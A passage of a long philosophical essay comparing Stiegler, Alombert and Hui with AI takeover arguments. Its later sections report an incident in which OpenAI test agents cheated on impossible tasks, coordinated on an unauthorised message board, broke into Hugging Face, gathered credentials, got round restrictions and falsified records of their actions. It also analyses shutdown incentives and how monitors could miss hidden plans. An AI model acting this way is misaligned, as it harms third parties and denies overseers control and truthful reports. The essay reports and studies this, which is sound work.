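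Her answer still puts too little blame on researchers and universities. Researchers, not an AI company, submitted the generated papers to the conference, and many of them work for universities that hire and promote people partly by how much they publish. Alvesson and Spicer's theory fits these universities well, because their staff can see that counting papers is a poor way to judge research, but few can safely say so before they have a permanent job. Universities were counting papers long before chatbots existed, and companies were already selling fake ones to researchers who needed them.

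## What Stiegler and his successors would do about it

Stiegler thought most institutions adjust slowly to new techniques. Universities that still count papers when a chatbot can write them are an example. He took this idea from Bertrand Gille, a French historian of technology, and it became the starting point for practical projects that his colleagues have continued since his death.

### Why remedies come late

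Gille called the techniques of a period a "technical system" because they depend on one another. Early steam engines, for example, pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more engines. When one part changes, the others soon follow. Laws, schools and customs change more slowly, because people have to argue about them and teach them to their children. According to an essay published by Biennale Warszawa, modern innovation always moves faster than social organisation and culture.

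Stiegler divided the process into two stages. A new technique first shocks society, because old habits and skills stop working. People then have to develop knowledge, rules and institutions that suit it. He called this a "doubly epokhal redoubling", after *epokhē*, Husserl's word for suspending everyday beliefs. France, for example, made primary school compulsory in 1882, decades after steam-powered mills had begun to employ children.

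A recent French rule on screens shows a similar delay. Smartphones spread from 2007 and tablets from 2010, but it was July 2025 before France forbade nurseries and other childcare services to expose children under three to screens. IRI, the institute Stiegler set up at the Centre Pompidou, welcomes the ban in its *Rapport d’activités 2025* (2025) as a late confirmation of its own work. The ban doesn't apply at home, where a tired parent needs a way to calm a toddler without a screen, so Stiegler's second stage requires new knowledge as well as new laws.

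Stiegler feared that digital companies had left no time for this second stage, and called the result "disruption". Business schools use the word approvingly for an innovation that makes an existing technology disappear. He wanted people to use the time that automation saves to learn and to decide what the automation is for, not to stop innovating.

Law doesn't always lag behind technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, though legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

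### The economy of contribution

Stiegler distinguished work (*travail*) from employment (*emploi*). Work is any activity through which people develop knowledge, paid or not. Employment is a paid job, which may teach them nothing. By these definitions, a volunteer who improves a Wikipedia article is working, and a clerk who follows the steps on a screen is only employed.

In an economy of contribution, society would pay for work in this sense. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* (Manche, 2021) traces part of the argument to the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang, who compared people to bees. A beekeeper sells the honey, but the bees do something more valuable by pollinating crops. Likewise, companies profit from languages, manners and skills that people learned from each other outside the office. Stiegler's model was free software, whose programmers share what they know instead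 of each doing one small task. In a text from March 2020, also published by Biennale Warszawa, he says that the hopes raised by free software came to look like lost illusions once social networks and smartphones took over.

IRI now also cites the research on model collapse to show that AI developers need fresh human writing, and concludes that society should recognise the value of such contributions. Developers may well need the writing, but that doesn't oblige them to pay for it. Writers can bargain only if the law lets them refuse to supply their texts, or if developers want something that isn't already online.

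Stiegler also thought that automation would soon destroy most employment. He relied on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were susceptible to automation within a decade or two. Manche replies that automation has usually accompanied rising employment. The car industry, for example, kept hiring after General Motors installed its first robot in 1961. She is right that the past gives little support to Stiegler's prediction, but she is too confident about the future. She thought self-driving vehicles very unlikely to appear in our lifetimes, but driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Stiegler's proposal doesn't depend on who is right, because a country with plenty of jobs would still have a problem if those jobs taught people nothing.

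### How a contributory income would work

Stiegler wanted to extend France's unemployment insurance for performing artists and technicians (*intermittents du spectacle*). A dancer who has worked 507 hours in twelve months can draw benefits between contracts over the following year and spend that time training, rehearsing or learning a new style. Attac's *Le régime des intermittents du spectacle, un modèle porteur dans une économie* praises this as one of the few schemes that pay for work outside employment.

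IRI has described how a contributory income might work for parents who attend its workshops on children and screens. A mother would receive the income from the time she began learning. To renew it, she would have to use her new knowledge in a temporary job, perhaps by running sessions for a town council or a firm's works council. Once the job ended, she could return to learning with a renewed income. She would have no boss in the usual sense, and could combine the income with ordinary wages.

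The condition for renewal is the controversial part. The social philosopher André Gorz, whose ideas Stiegler used, came to favour an unconditional basic income. He feared that if the state paid for particular activities, people would start doing them for the money. Stiegler feared that without a condition, companies would fill people's free time with entertainment and advertising. He did accept a minimum unconditional income for people who couldn't contribute.

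Both fears are reasonable, but Stiegler's solution, unlike Gorz's, requires somebody to decide which activities count. If cooking for neighbours qualifies, a clerk must still decide whether cooking for one's own children does. Manche adds that people on this income would never quite know how much they would earn, and could exploit themselves by taking on more and more work. IRI has itself warned that new kinds of work carry a risk of self-exploitation, citing Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do tiny online tasks for small payments. The performing artists' scheme avoids some of these difficulties because officials mostly need to count hours under contract and don't have to judge what a dancer learned between shows.

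### What happened at Plaine Commune

Stiegler got a chance to try his ideas in Plaine Commune, a group of municipalities just north of Paris with nearly half a million inhabitants and a lot of poverty. On 5 May 2016, Emmanuel Macron, then the minister for industry, and two other ministers wrote to the group's president, Patrick Braouezec, asking him to launch a pilot "contributory learning territory" with IRI and a local research centre (IRI, 2017). Braouezec and Stiegler presented the plan that September at a festival run by the communist newspaper *L'Humanité*. *For a "disruption, European style"* (Ferreira, 2016) describes the plan as based on open source and a contributory income.

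The researchers began by interviewing people who knew the area. One interview, summarised by IRI (2016), includes a complaint that local firms didn't hire local people and that some families' relationship to work had been broken for up to three generations. In 2017, IRI and its partners advertised funded doctorates in any discipline for researchers to work on such problems with residents.

IRI (2020) describes the method that followed from these interviews. Residents, professionals and researchers meet in workshops, where they agree on how to judge the value of what they learn. They then plan how others could use the new knowledge, give it a recognised label, and find a way to include it in accounts.

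The best-documented workshops concern small children and screens. They began around 2017 at a public mother-and-child health centre in Saint-Denis, under the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil. Parents, staff and researchers discussed how screens were affecting families and what might replace screens. A larger training programme, *Raisonnons nos écrans* (roughly, "let's be sensible about our screens"), started in 2022 with money from the French government's mission against drugs and addiction.

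Each group met nine times. Participants studied their own habits, the tricks that apps use to hold attention, and what a child needs from adults. They acted out difficult situations and shared ways of cutting down on screen use. The organisers also taught that screens are *pharmaka*, so that participants would look for better uses of them instead of a scapegoat.

By the end of the programme in June 2025, 55 childcare and health professionals and 34 parents had taken part. Before the course, 65% of the health professionals and 80% of the families said they didn't know enough to deal with the subject. Afterwards, 90% of all participants said they were well enough equipped. They also reported less screen time and clearer rules at home.

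These results are encouraging but weak. People who have given their time to nine sessions and like the organisers tend to say they learned something. Nobody compared them with similar parents who hadn't taken the course. The answers also can't show whether the children spoke or slept better. IRI cites a large French study in which two-year-olds with more screen time went on to have more trouble with sleep, learning and attention. However, crowded homes and exhausted parents may explain both the screen time and these problems.

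The contributory income has made much less progress. In 2025, parents' entitlement to it was still only simulated. That year, IRI and Plaine Commune made the first small payments in a local currency called ECO, notably to people in cooking workshops. The project then stopped because its funding from the legacy of the 2024 Olympics had ended. Nobody yet knows whether a regular contributory income would lead people to learn more.

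Other projects have continued. In one, residents use Luanti, an open-source video game engine, to design changes to their neighbourhood. IRI has also begun planning a "clinic of AIs" for people who suffer at work after their employer introduces AI. It would use the same method as the screen workshops, but so far IRI has produced only a first white paper.

### Software with room for disagreement

Stiegler also wanted to change the software itself. In a passage that Alombert quotes from his 2020 book *Bifurquer*, he calls for data structures with fields for interpretation and deliberation, and for algorithms that help people with both. He gives no specification, but we can imagine one. A video platform's records might contain the viewer's number, the time and the seconds watched. Its programmers could add fields for a comment on a particular moment, the type of comment (such as a question or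 an objection), and replies. Software could then find the moments that viewers disagree about, show those viewers each other's reasons, and leave them to settle the disagreement.

Wikipedia already works somewhat like this. Every article has a public version history and a talk page where editors argue about it. Programs undo obvious vandalism within seconds, but editors can reverse these changes. Alombert concedes that Wikipedia has many problems, but she thinks readers are right to trust articles that have been through this process more than a chatbot's output.

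Her other example is Tournesol, a video recommender run by a French-speaking association led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. Its contributors judge which videos are in the public interest by comparing them two at a time on published criteria such as reliability, clarity and the importance of the subject. The software turns these comparisons into scores.

Suppose five Tournesol contributors compare the earlier clips about baking and quarrelling drivers, of which the feed chose the quarrel. They rate relative importance on a scale from −10 (the quarrel is much more important) to 10 (the baking clip is much more important). Four give 3, 4, 4 and 5, which average 4. A fifth, who wants to sabotage the result, gives −10, which lowers the average to 1.2. The median, or middle value, is still 4. Tournesol uses a more complicated calculation, but it also limits how far any one contributor can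 move a score.

Such a system replaces a prediction of what viewers will do with a judgement about what is worth watching. Its designers still have to decide whose judgement matters. People who volunteer to spend an evening comparing videos are unlikely to be representative of the public. Asking each user for their own preferences has a drawback too. In a study of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users said they wanted would reduce angry content, but might also show people fewer posts from their political opponents.

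Few people will leave YouTube for a small non-profit, so Alombert also wants new laws. A 2026 discussion at the Digital Writing Research Laboratory in Montreal covered her work on legal and technical ways to ensure diverse recommendations on platforms such as YouTube. She supports what she and others call algorithmic pluralism, which would let users choose who ranks their feed. YouTube would still host the videos, but a newspaper, a library or Tournesol could recommend them.

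The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. Alombert's proposal goes further, because it would let outsiders compete to provide the ranking. Its weakness is that most people keep the default setting, though a regulator could deal with this by making people choose a recommender when they open an account. Even those who switch may still be influenced by the old feed, as X users were when they kept following the activists its algorithm had shown them.

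### Hui's culture of prosthesis

Yuk Hui focuses more on how people think about machines than on particular institutions. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023), he complains that the technology industry and its critics both imagine AI as an artificial person who will replace real ones. Companies then build products to match this picture, and workers ask which of their jobs will be left. Hui proposes developing "an adequate culture of prosthesis" instead, in which people design machines to help users realise their potential. He connects this with the economist Amartya Sen, who judged a society by what its members are actually able to do and be.

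The school trial in Turkey makes this vague phrase concrete. The hints from GPT Tutor are closer to what Hui means by a prosthesis than the ready-made answers from GPT Base. Since both used the same model, Hui is right that the way designers imagine the relationship can matter as much as the machine's abilities. He also argues that universities should put less effort into banning ChatGPT and more into the kind of technology they train students to build.

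The second part of his programme, "technodiversity", follows from his view that different cultures could develop technology in different ways. He argues that the American Dream and the Chinese Dream currently serve the same consumerism. He wants people to adapt technology to their various ways of life, to preserve a variety of techniques and ways of thinking.

Stiegler agreed with much of this. In a March 2020 text written partly as a reply to Hui, he calls for a new theory of computer science that would treat diversity as a necessity. But he says he won't present the central argument there, so he explains why he wants the theory but gives little detail about what it would contain.

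Jiang and colleagues got similar answers from Chinese and American chatbots, which suggests that competition between countries won't produce technodiversity on its own. Developers in both countries train the same kind of model on much of the same text. Tournesol differs more from an ordinary feed than two rival chatbots differ from each other, because Tournesol collects people's judgements while the feed records their reactions. Even that difference is far from the deep cultural ones that interest Hui. He doesn't say how a small country could afford to develop its own kind of AI, or how anyone would recognise a technique that came from a different view of the world.

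### Is it only "technoreformism"?

Marxist critics think these remedies don't address the cause of the harm. Bunyard (2012), in *Technoreformism*, argues that Stiegler prefers "good" capitalism to "bad" capitalism when the real problem is that capital seeks profit regardless of everything else. On this view, Stiegler mistakes the harms of an economic system for faults in the design of its technology. A company that earns money from time spent on its app won't use Tournesol to rank its videos, however good the ranking is.

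Bunyard traces the mistake to two steps in Stiegler's reasoning. Stiegler says that the present system of recording and calculation is a *pharmakon* and that it is capitalist, and concludes that people should try to turn capitalism into a cure. But even if every technique can heal, it doesn't follow that every economic system can. Someone can think the printing press is a *pharmakon* and still want to take it away from its owner. Stiegler also says that nearly everyone is now a proletarian. This makes it hard to see who is exploiting whom, because Greenspan and a warehouse worker seem to be on the same side if both have lost their knowledge.

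Manche finds the same attitude at Plaine Commune. She says the telecoms company Orange and the software company Dassault Systèmes helped pay for research there and expected a share of the market in return. In her view, the project mainly made residents more employable and the area more attractive to investors. One person interviewed in 2016 had hoped for "an alternative to capitalism".

In an interview published by April, a French association that promotes free software, Stiegler says that capitalism may be unable to overcome its contradictions but can find ways to postpone the consequences. When factories produced more than people could buy, for example, companies turned workers into consumers. Anyone who waits for the system to collapse may therefore wait a long time, while children grow up under it. Stiegler also feared that a sudden collapse would bring war and chaos, which gave him a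 reason beyond timidity to favor reform.

A second reply is that changing who owns a technology doesn't necessarily change what it does to people. If the Turkish state had owned GPT Base, pupils would still have copied its answers. A public broadcaster whose budget depended on the size of its audience could build a feed as hard to put down as TikTok. Bunyard might say that in both cases the owner would still be competing for numbers as companies do. That is partly true in the broadcaster's case but not in the pupils' case.

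Bunyard's objection is strongest on funding. Stiegler's colleagues could design a contributory income, but it stopped when the Olympic funding ended, and none of their ideas gave anyone a reason to replace that funding. Alombert's proposals depend less on goodwill because a law can force a profitable company to open its feed to competitors. Her proposals still need a majority in parliament, and companies can afford to lobby against them.

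### How would anyone know that it worked?

The trials are small. The screen programme reached 34 parents in four years in an area with tens of thousands of children. Stiegler could fairly answer that he meant to start locally, since families in Saint-Denis may need something different from families in a mountain village. IRI mentions similar efforts in Strasbourg and in the upper Aude valley in southern France, and it wants others to adapt its approach, but small trials help others only if their organisers measure the results.

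IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2017/2018* (2019) lists "indicators of negentropic impact" as one of the main elements of the trial, and the method has participants help choose them. Parents know things about their families that a visiting economist would miss, so it makes sense to consult them. But if people choose the indicators as they go along, they can always find one on which they have improved. Stiegler made this problem harder to avoid by telling the magazine Solidarum that he couldn't say precisely or definitively what a contributory learning territory was.

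IRI could keep the parents' indicators and still run a fair test. It would have to fix the indicators before a course began, then assign applicants at random to that course or to one a year later. It could measure each family's phone use from the phones' logs, which are more reliable than asking the family. At the end of the year, a speech therapist who didn't know which families had taken the course could test the children's language. If the first group had done no better than the second by then, the course would have failed as a remedy, even if participants said it had helped.

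Such a test would miss a result that mattered a great deal to Stiegler, who wanted people to create new knowledge and pass it on, not just use their phones less. Some of the Saint-Denis parents have set up an association, En Veille, and now run their own workshops and parents' cafés. This is better evidence of recovered knowledge than the 90% who said they felt equipped, because these parents are teaching others. To find out whether the knowledge lasts, researchers would have to return in a few years and see whether the people these parents taught have begun to teach too.

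## The objection to fears of superintelligence, and the replies

Stiegler's remedies assume that people can still change a technique once they see what it does to them. Alignment researchers fear that a very capable AI system might prevent people from changing it. Stiegler, Alombert and Hui object to the view of machines behind this fear, though for different reasons.

### The takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed it in *Human Compatible* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The books differ a good deal, but they share roughly four steps:

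1. Capable AI systems pursue goals. Customers want an agent that will still book their trip when the first hotel is full, so developers train systems to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way.
2. The goals that come out of training may differ from the intended ones, since a system can score well while aiming at something else.
3. Many goals make resources and continued operation useful. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody has switched it off.
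4. A system abler than its overseers may resist correction and succeed.

A small calculation shows how the last two steps are connected. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that an operator will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it tries to disable the switch, and a failed attempt ends the task, its expected score equals its chance of success. Disabling the switch therefore scores better only if that chance is above 90%, so an agent whose chance rises from 50% to 95% has reason to change its behaviour even though its goal is the same. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore little evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal would behave.

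The result depends on the goal, and Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose such a machine calculates that a plan has a 70% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 30% chance of losing the user 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4 points. Letting the user review the plan first has an expected value of 7, because the user will block the plan if it is bad. This machine does better by letting the user switch it off, as long as the user can tell a good plan from a bad one.

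The argument concerns only what may happen. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the conclusion a chance of about 24%. An objection that halved the chance of one step would still leave 12%, which is high for a disaster on this scale. Critics therefore have to show that at least one step is very unlikely, not just open to doubt.

### Kelly's squirrel

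In his 2018 Shanghai lecture, Stiegler discussed the subject through Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who had called superhuman AI a myth. Kelly complains that Bostrom draws intelligence as a line rising from a small animal to a genius, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". He prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis, in which species spread outwards from the centre of a disk. Bacteria and cockroaches have reproduced successfully for as long as our own ancestors have, so Kelly considers them as highly evolved as us. Abilities don't fit on a single scale either, since a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

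Kelly objects to the idea of a system more capable than its overseers. If intelligence isn't a single scale, it makes little sense to say that a machine is generally more intelligent than people.

Stiegler uses Kelly's argument but faults him for ignoring exosomatisation, the growth of organs outside the body. Kelly points out that engineers bolted propellers to a fixed wing instead of copying the flapping of birds, and he expects them to invent new kinds of thinking in the same way. Stiegler replies that this is exosomatisation. He argues that people make a bow because an arrow is faster than they are, and that building machines that beat humans is "the very goal of exosomatization". He adds that Kelly lists separate mental functions, such as deduction and short-term memory, but overlooks that knowing and judging are also social.

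Superhuman ability in a machine therefore didn't surprise Stiegler. He worried whether people would keep enough knowledge to deal with its harmful effects. In the lecture, he doesn't consider a machine that works against attempts to correct it, so his criticism of Kelly neither strengthens nor weakens the takeover argument.

Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence in nature, but Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on one. A system that could plan, write software and persuade people better than its overseers can might resist them successfully even if it were very bad at other tasks.

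AI abilities also rise together more than Kelly's account would lead us to expect. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, into one index. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each test, so that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a is 1, a model whose capability is two points above a test's difficulty should score about 88%, and a model two points below should score about 12%. A single number for each model works reasonably well here because models that do better on one test usually do better on others.

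Kelly could fairly reply that a decathlon score is also a single number, even though running and throwing are different skills. Developers train their models for many tasks at once, which may be why the scores rise together. But the correlation is a safety problem whatever its cause, because a company that makes a model better at programming will probably also make it better at breaking into computers, even if it doesn't want to.

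### The robot double

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Elon Musk were among those who signed. Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, quotes the letter's question of whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us".

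Alombert calls this mythology. She thinks it continues a habit of attributing minds to devices, which also gave us "smart" phones and "machine learning". Gilbert Simondon had already criticised what he called the mythical representation of the robot, in which the machine is a double of the human being, with a soul and a separate existence, even though people design, build and use it. Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects, said in a 1980 lecture that phrases such as "artificial brain" had begun as legitimate scientific models but had become advertising. They now served to hide "la présence de décideurs derrière l'anonymat de la machine" (the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine).

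Alombert doesn't deny that digital technology is dangerous, but she thinks the letter poses the problem badly. In her view, we should ask what automating language will do to our minds and societies, not whether machines will become intelligent.

If she is right that an AI with a separate existence is a myth, the claim that AI systems pursue goals also looks doubtful. Azaïs, who follows the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, makes a related point about the "singularity", the supposed moment when technological progress escapes human control. He describes it as the moment when AI attains a form of consciousness.

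However, the takeover argument requires only goal-directed behaviour, not consciousness. A chess program doesn't want anything, but if its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Stiegler's own definition of intelligence supports this reply, since it doesn't require a goal to be conscious. By that definition, a machine could pursue a goal nobody meant it to have without being anybody's double.

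Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, gives an older example. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't. Such a network can behave purposively because its organisation tends towards a particular state, without needing to represent that state as a reason for acting. Lee uses this to criticise Hui's latest book, *Kant Machine*, which he thinks moves too quickly from feedback to autonomy. He recalls Kant's example of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once someone has wound it up. Similarly, an AI model works towards an objective it didn't choose.

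Lee has a good argument against calling AI free, but an unfree system can still be dangerous, because it could resist correction while pursuing an objective that somebody else gave it. The lack of freedom matters more for assigning blame. As Lee says, overstating a machine's autonomy hides the corporate decisions and human labour behind it.

The pause letter is a poor example of this. It said that decisions about such systems must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", which drew attention to the people who decide. It also raised propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, which are close to Alombert's concerns. Canguilhem's criticism better fits the one-sentence statement that the heads of several leading AI companies signed in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't mention who was creating the risk, and their companies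 went on building more powerful systems.

Azaïs also suspects that stories about machines turning on their makers discourage more rational criticism of technology. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a similar idea in survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may have to choose which bill to take up first.

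### Hui on the end of the world

Hui objects more to the mood in which people discuss AI than to any single step of the argument. He begins with Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history are a secular form of eschatology, the religious doctrine of the end of the world. Hui thinks a similar expectation of an ending now obscures what is new about AI. He calls the singularity a myth that is "misleading and also harmful" when people present it as the near future. Three months after the pause letter, he proposed suspending our stereotypes of humanlike machines instead of AI development.

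An idea's religious origins don't show that it is false. Hui makes this point himself when he observes that climate collapse, like the revolt of the robots, makes people think of the end times, and then says that fighting climate change should be our top priority. A danger from AI could also be real even if it comes with an apocalyptic story, so we have to look at the evidence for each.

Hui also compares AI with trains, cars and aeroplanes, which frightened people at first, though few now fear that such machines will escape human control. Yet much of his essay explains why today's machines are different. A mechanical watch stops when one gear fails, whereas a machine with feedback can detect an error and adjust. This ability lets a system keep pursuing a goal when something blocks its way, so Hui's best observation about AI weakens his comparison with cars.

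He is more convincing when he suggests that people who expect machines to replace them think too little about how to live with machines. But he is sometimes apocalyptic himself. He borrows Gregory Bateson's description of an alcoholic who can't stop until he hits bottom, and wonders whether humanity can escape that fate.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar criticism without the theology, objecting that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species. It presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and maintains that this doesn't require drastic policies. This implies that overseers can keep correcting their systems as the systems improve, which directly contradicts the last step of the takeover argument.

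### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Hundreds of the agents ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators study the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that had no permission to communicate set up a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

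Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. They soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. But according to METR, they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The text the agents generated while working shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Over 90% of those already active on the board when the attack began joined in anyway.

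OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The incident supports the first three steps of the takeover argument. The agents kept working for days, even on tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI wanted to measure their skill at hacking, but the agents pursued a passing score. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run and that the training had reinforced it. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

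The evidence on resisting correction is more mixed. In early July, before the break-in, OpenAI rebuilt a service that agents had misused, but agents found new ways around the restrictions within days. METR also found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had falsified parts of the record of their actions. However, these were small tests, and in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also did not generally protect themselves, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help others. People did stop the agents in the end, when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

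The message board fits Stiegler's account of memory well. An agent with an impossible task set up the board to ask for help. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task found it, and the first shared a dossier of its research. The second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Stiegler had complained that Kelly ignored memory outside the body, and here such memory made a group of machines more capable. Researchers who test agents one at a time could easily miss this effect.

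In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses a commentator who warned against talk of "rogue AI" because the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom accepts the facts but finds the conclusion deeply misleading. The models were still trying to maximise their score on OpenAI's test, which he thinks closely resembles the classic thought experiment about AI risk. In Bostrom's best-known version, a machine that has to make paperclips keeps to that goal but pursues it in a way nobody wanted, turning everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them.

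### Whose failure was it?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the focus should be on the company. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks attributing autonomy or intent to the models is convenient for OpenAI because it absolves the company and makes its products look powerful. Fortune (2026) makes a similar objection to the phrase "going rogue", and Lawfare writes of OpenAI's disclosure that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". These objections apply Canguilhem's point about hidden decision-makers to an actual event.

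OpenAI's own account gives Khlaaf a lot of support. The company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it gives its customers, and didn't use the software it already had for monitoring what agents write while reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorised message board in late May.

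OpenAI was therefore responsible, but this doesn't refute the alignment researchers. If a factory owner runs a boiler without a safety valve and it explodes, the owner is at fault, but the pressure was still real. Khlaaf explains why nobody stopped the agents, while the takeover argument explains why there was something to stop. Unlike a boiler, the agents also searched for new openings after OpenAI had closed the old ones.

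OpenAI's August account is also a poor advertisement, since the company admits in it that monitors were missing and signs were ignored. But outsiders still can't say how much of the agents' behaviour came from its training choices. METR didn't examine this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrower set of questions. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and they describe that AI as often unreliable.

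The practical disagreement is about how long ordinary precautions will work. Khlaaf's diagnosis suggests that a careful company could have run the same models safely, and the monitoring results make this plausible. An investigator writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence is much less confident, and warns that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". Monitoring would have worked in July partly because the agents wrote their plans in text that software could read, and generally didn't try to disguise them. A system that learned to hide its plans would be harder to monitor. Companies could test for this by planting simulated attacks in their own tests and seeing whether their monitors catch a smaller share as models improve.

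### Stiegler's own predictions of collapse

If alignment researchers can be dismissed as prophets of doom, so can Stiegler. In Shanghai, he said that the Anthropocene was reaching its end, "which must then also be ours". He described societies as large organisms that can collapse, and thought a new organisation of knowledge was the only way to avoid collapse. He expected people to lose the ability to correct their course because of artificial stupidity, not to lose a struggle with a machine. But he was still predicting catastrophe, and Hui's criticism of apocalyptic thinking applies to his former teacher too.

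*Crediting Stiegler*, Moore's introduction to a 2024 journal issue on Stiegler's legacy, discusses the charge that Stiegler was dogmatic. Moore had worked with him. Stiegler attacked computational systems for their "blind certainty", yet he wrote with great certainty himself. One contributor, David-François Sebbah, hears an "almost oracular tone" in the later books. Another, Jean-Hugues Barthélémy, thinks that from about 2010 Stiegler coined words without developing them into concepts. In the early volumes of *Technics and Time*, Stiegler worked patiently through Husserl and Heidegger, but in the later ones he moved quickly between sources and gave too little evidence for his claims. He fervently denied that he was a catastrophist, although the book in which he did so is subtitled *L'Immense régression* (The Immense Regression).

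Moore attributes the change to exhaustion. Stiegler also liked Bateson's example of the alcoholic, and Moore applies it to him. The alcoholic can't stop drinking because it has become part of his identity, and he would have to find a new one. Moore suggests that a tired Stiegler held on to his own doctrines in the same way. In despairing moments, he privately dismissed the Plaine Commune project as a failure, while in print he called for an "unconditional belief" in a better age that he admitted could arrive only by a miracle. Moore adds that exhaustion didn't necessarily make Stiegler wrong.

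This sympathetic explanation may be true, but it doesn't help readers decide which of Stiegler's claims to keep. They still have to check each claim, as they would with any other author. The same applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title expresses as much certainty as anything Stiegler wrote. In Shanghai, Stiegler gave no date for the collapse and named no result that would show he was wrong. Bostrom couldn't date a takeover either, but he did argue that systems with very different tasks would tend to seek resources and access. Researchers can test for this tendency, and they found it in July 2026.

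## Can an obedient AI still do this harm?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do. Suppose instead that a woman's AI assistant does only what she asks. It writes her letters, plans her budget and drafts her replies to her son's school, and she is pleased with all of it. After five years she can no longer write a difficult letter herself, and she can't tell whether the assistant's letters are any good. An alignment researcher who tested the assistant might find nothing wrong with it, but Stiegler would say the woman had been proletarianised.

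The two views seem furthest apart on this case. Yet several AI safety researchers have described harms of this kind in their own terms.

### Enfeeblement

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists eight speculative hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Besides deception and power-seeking, the list includes "enfeeblement", in which know-how erodes because people delegate a growing number of important functions to machines. In this scenario, humanity eventually loses the ability to govern itself and depends completely on machines, as in the film *WALL-E*.

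This harm can happen even when AI does what it is told. As AI gets faster and cheaper at more kinds of work, organisations may voluntarily hand over control to keep up. Displaced workers may find it hard to re-enter an automated industry, and people then have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills.

Enfeeblement and proletarianisation both begin when people delegate work to machines and end with people not knowing how to do it. But Hendrycks and Mazeika expect the problem to arise as AI approaches human ability, whereas Stiegler thought it had begun in nineteenth-century factories. Hendrycks and Mazeika's short account also doesn't distinguish between kinds of know-how or discuss how people might regain it.

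They do provide a formula that shows why lost skill should matter even to someone who cares only about accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The signs in the formula show only that the factors interact, so it isn't meant for exact calculation. It still helps when considering, for example, a hospital whose software might fail. The hospital's ability to cope depends partly on whether its nurses can run a ward on paper for a day. If they have forgotten how, the risk is higher even though the software is just as reliable.

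### Institutions that need people

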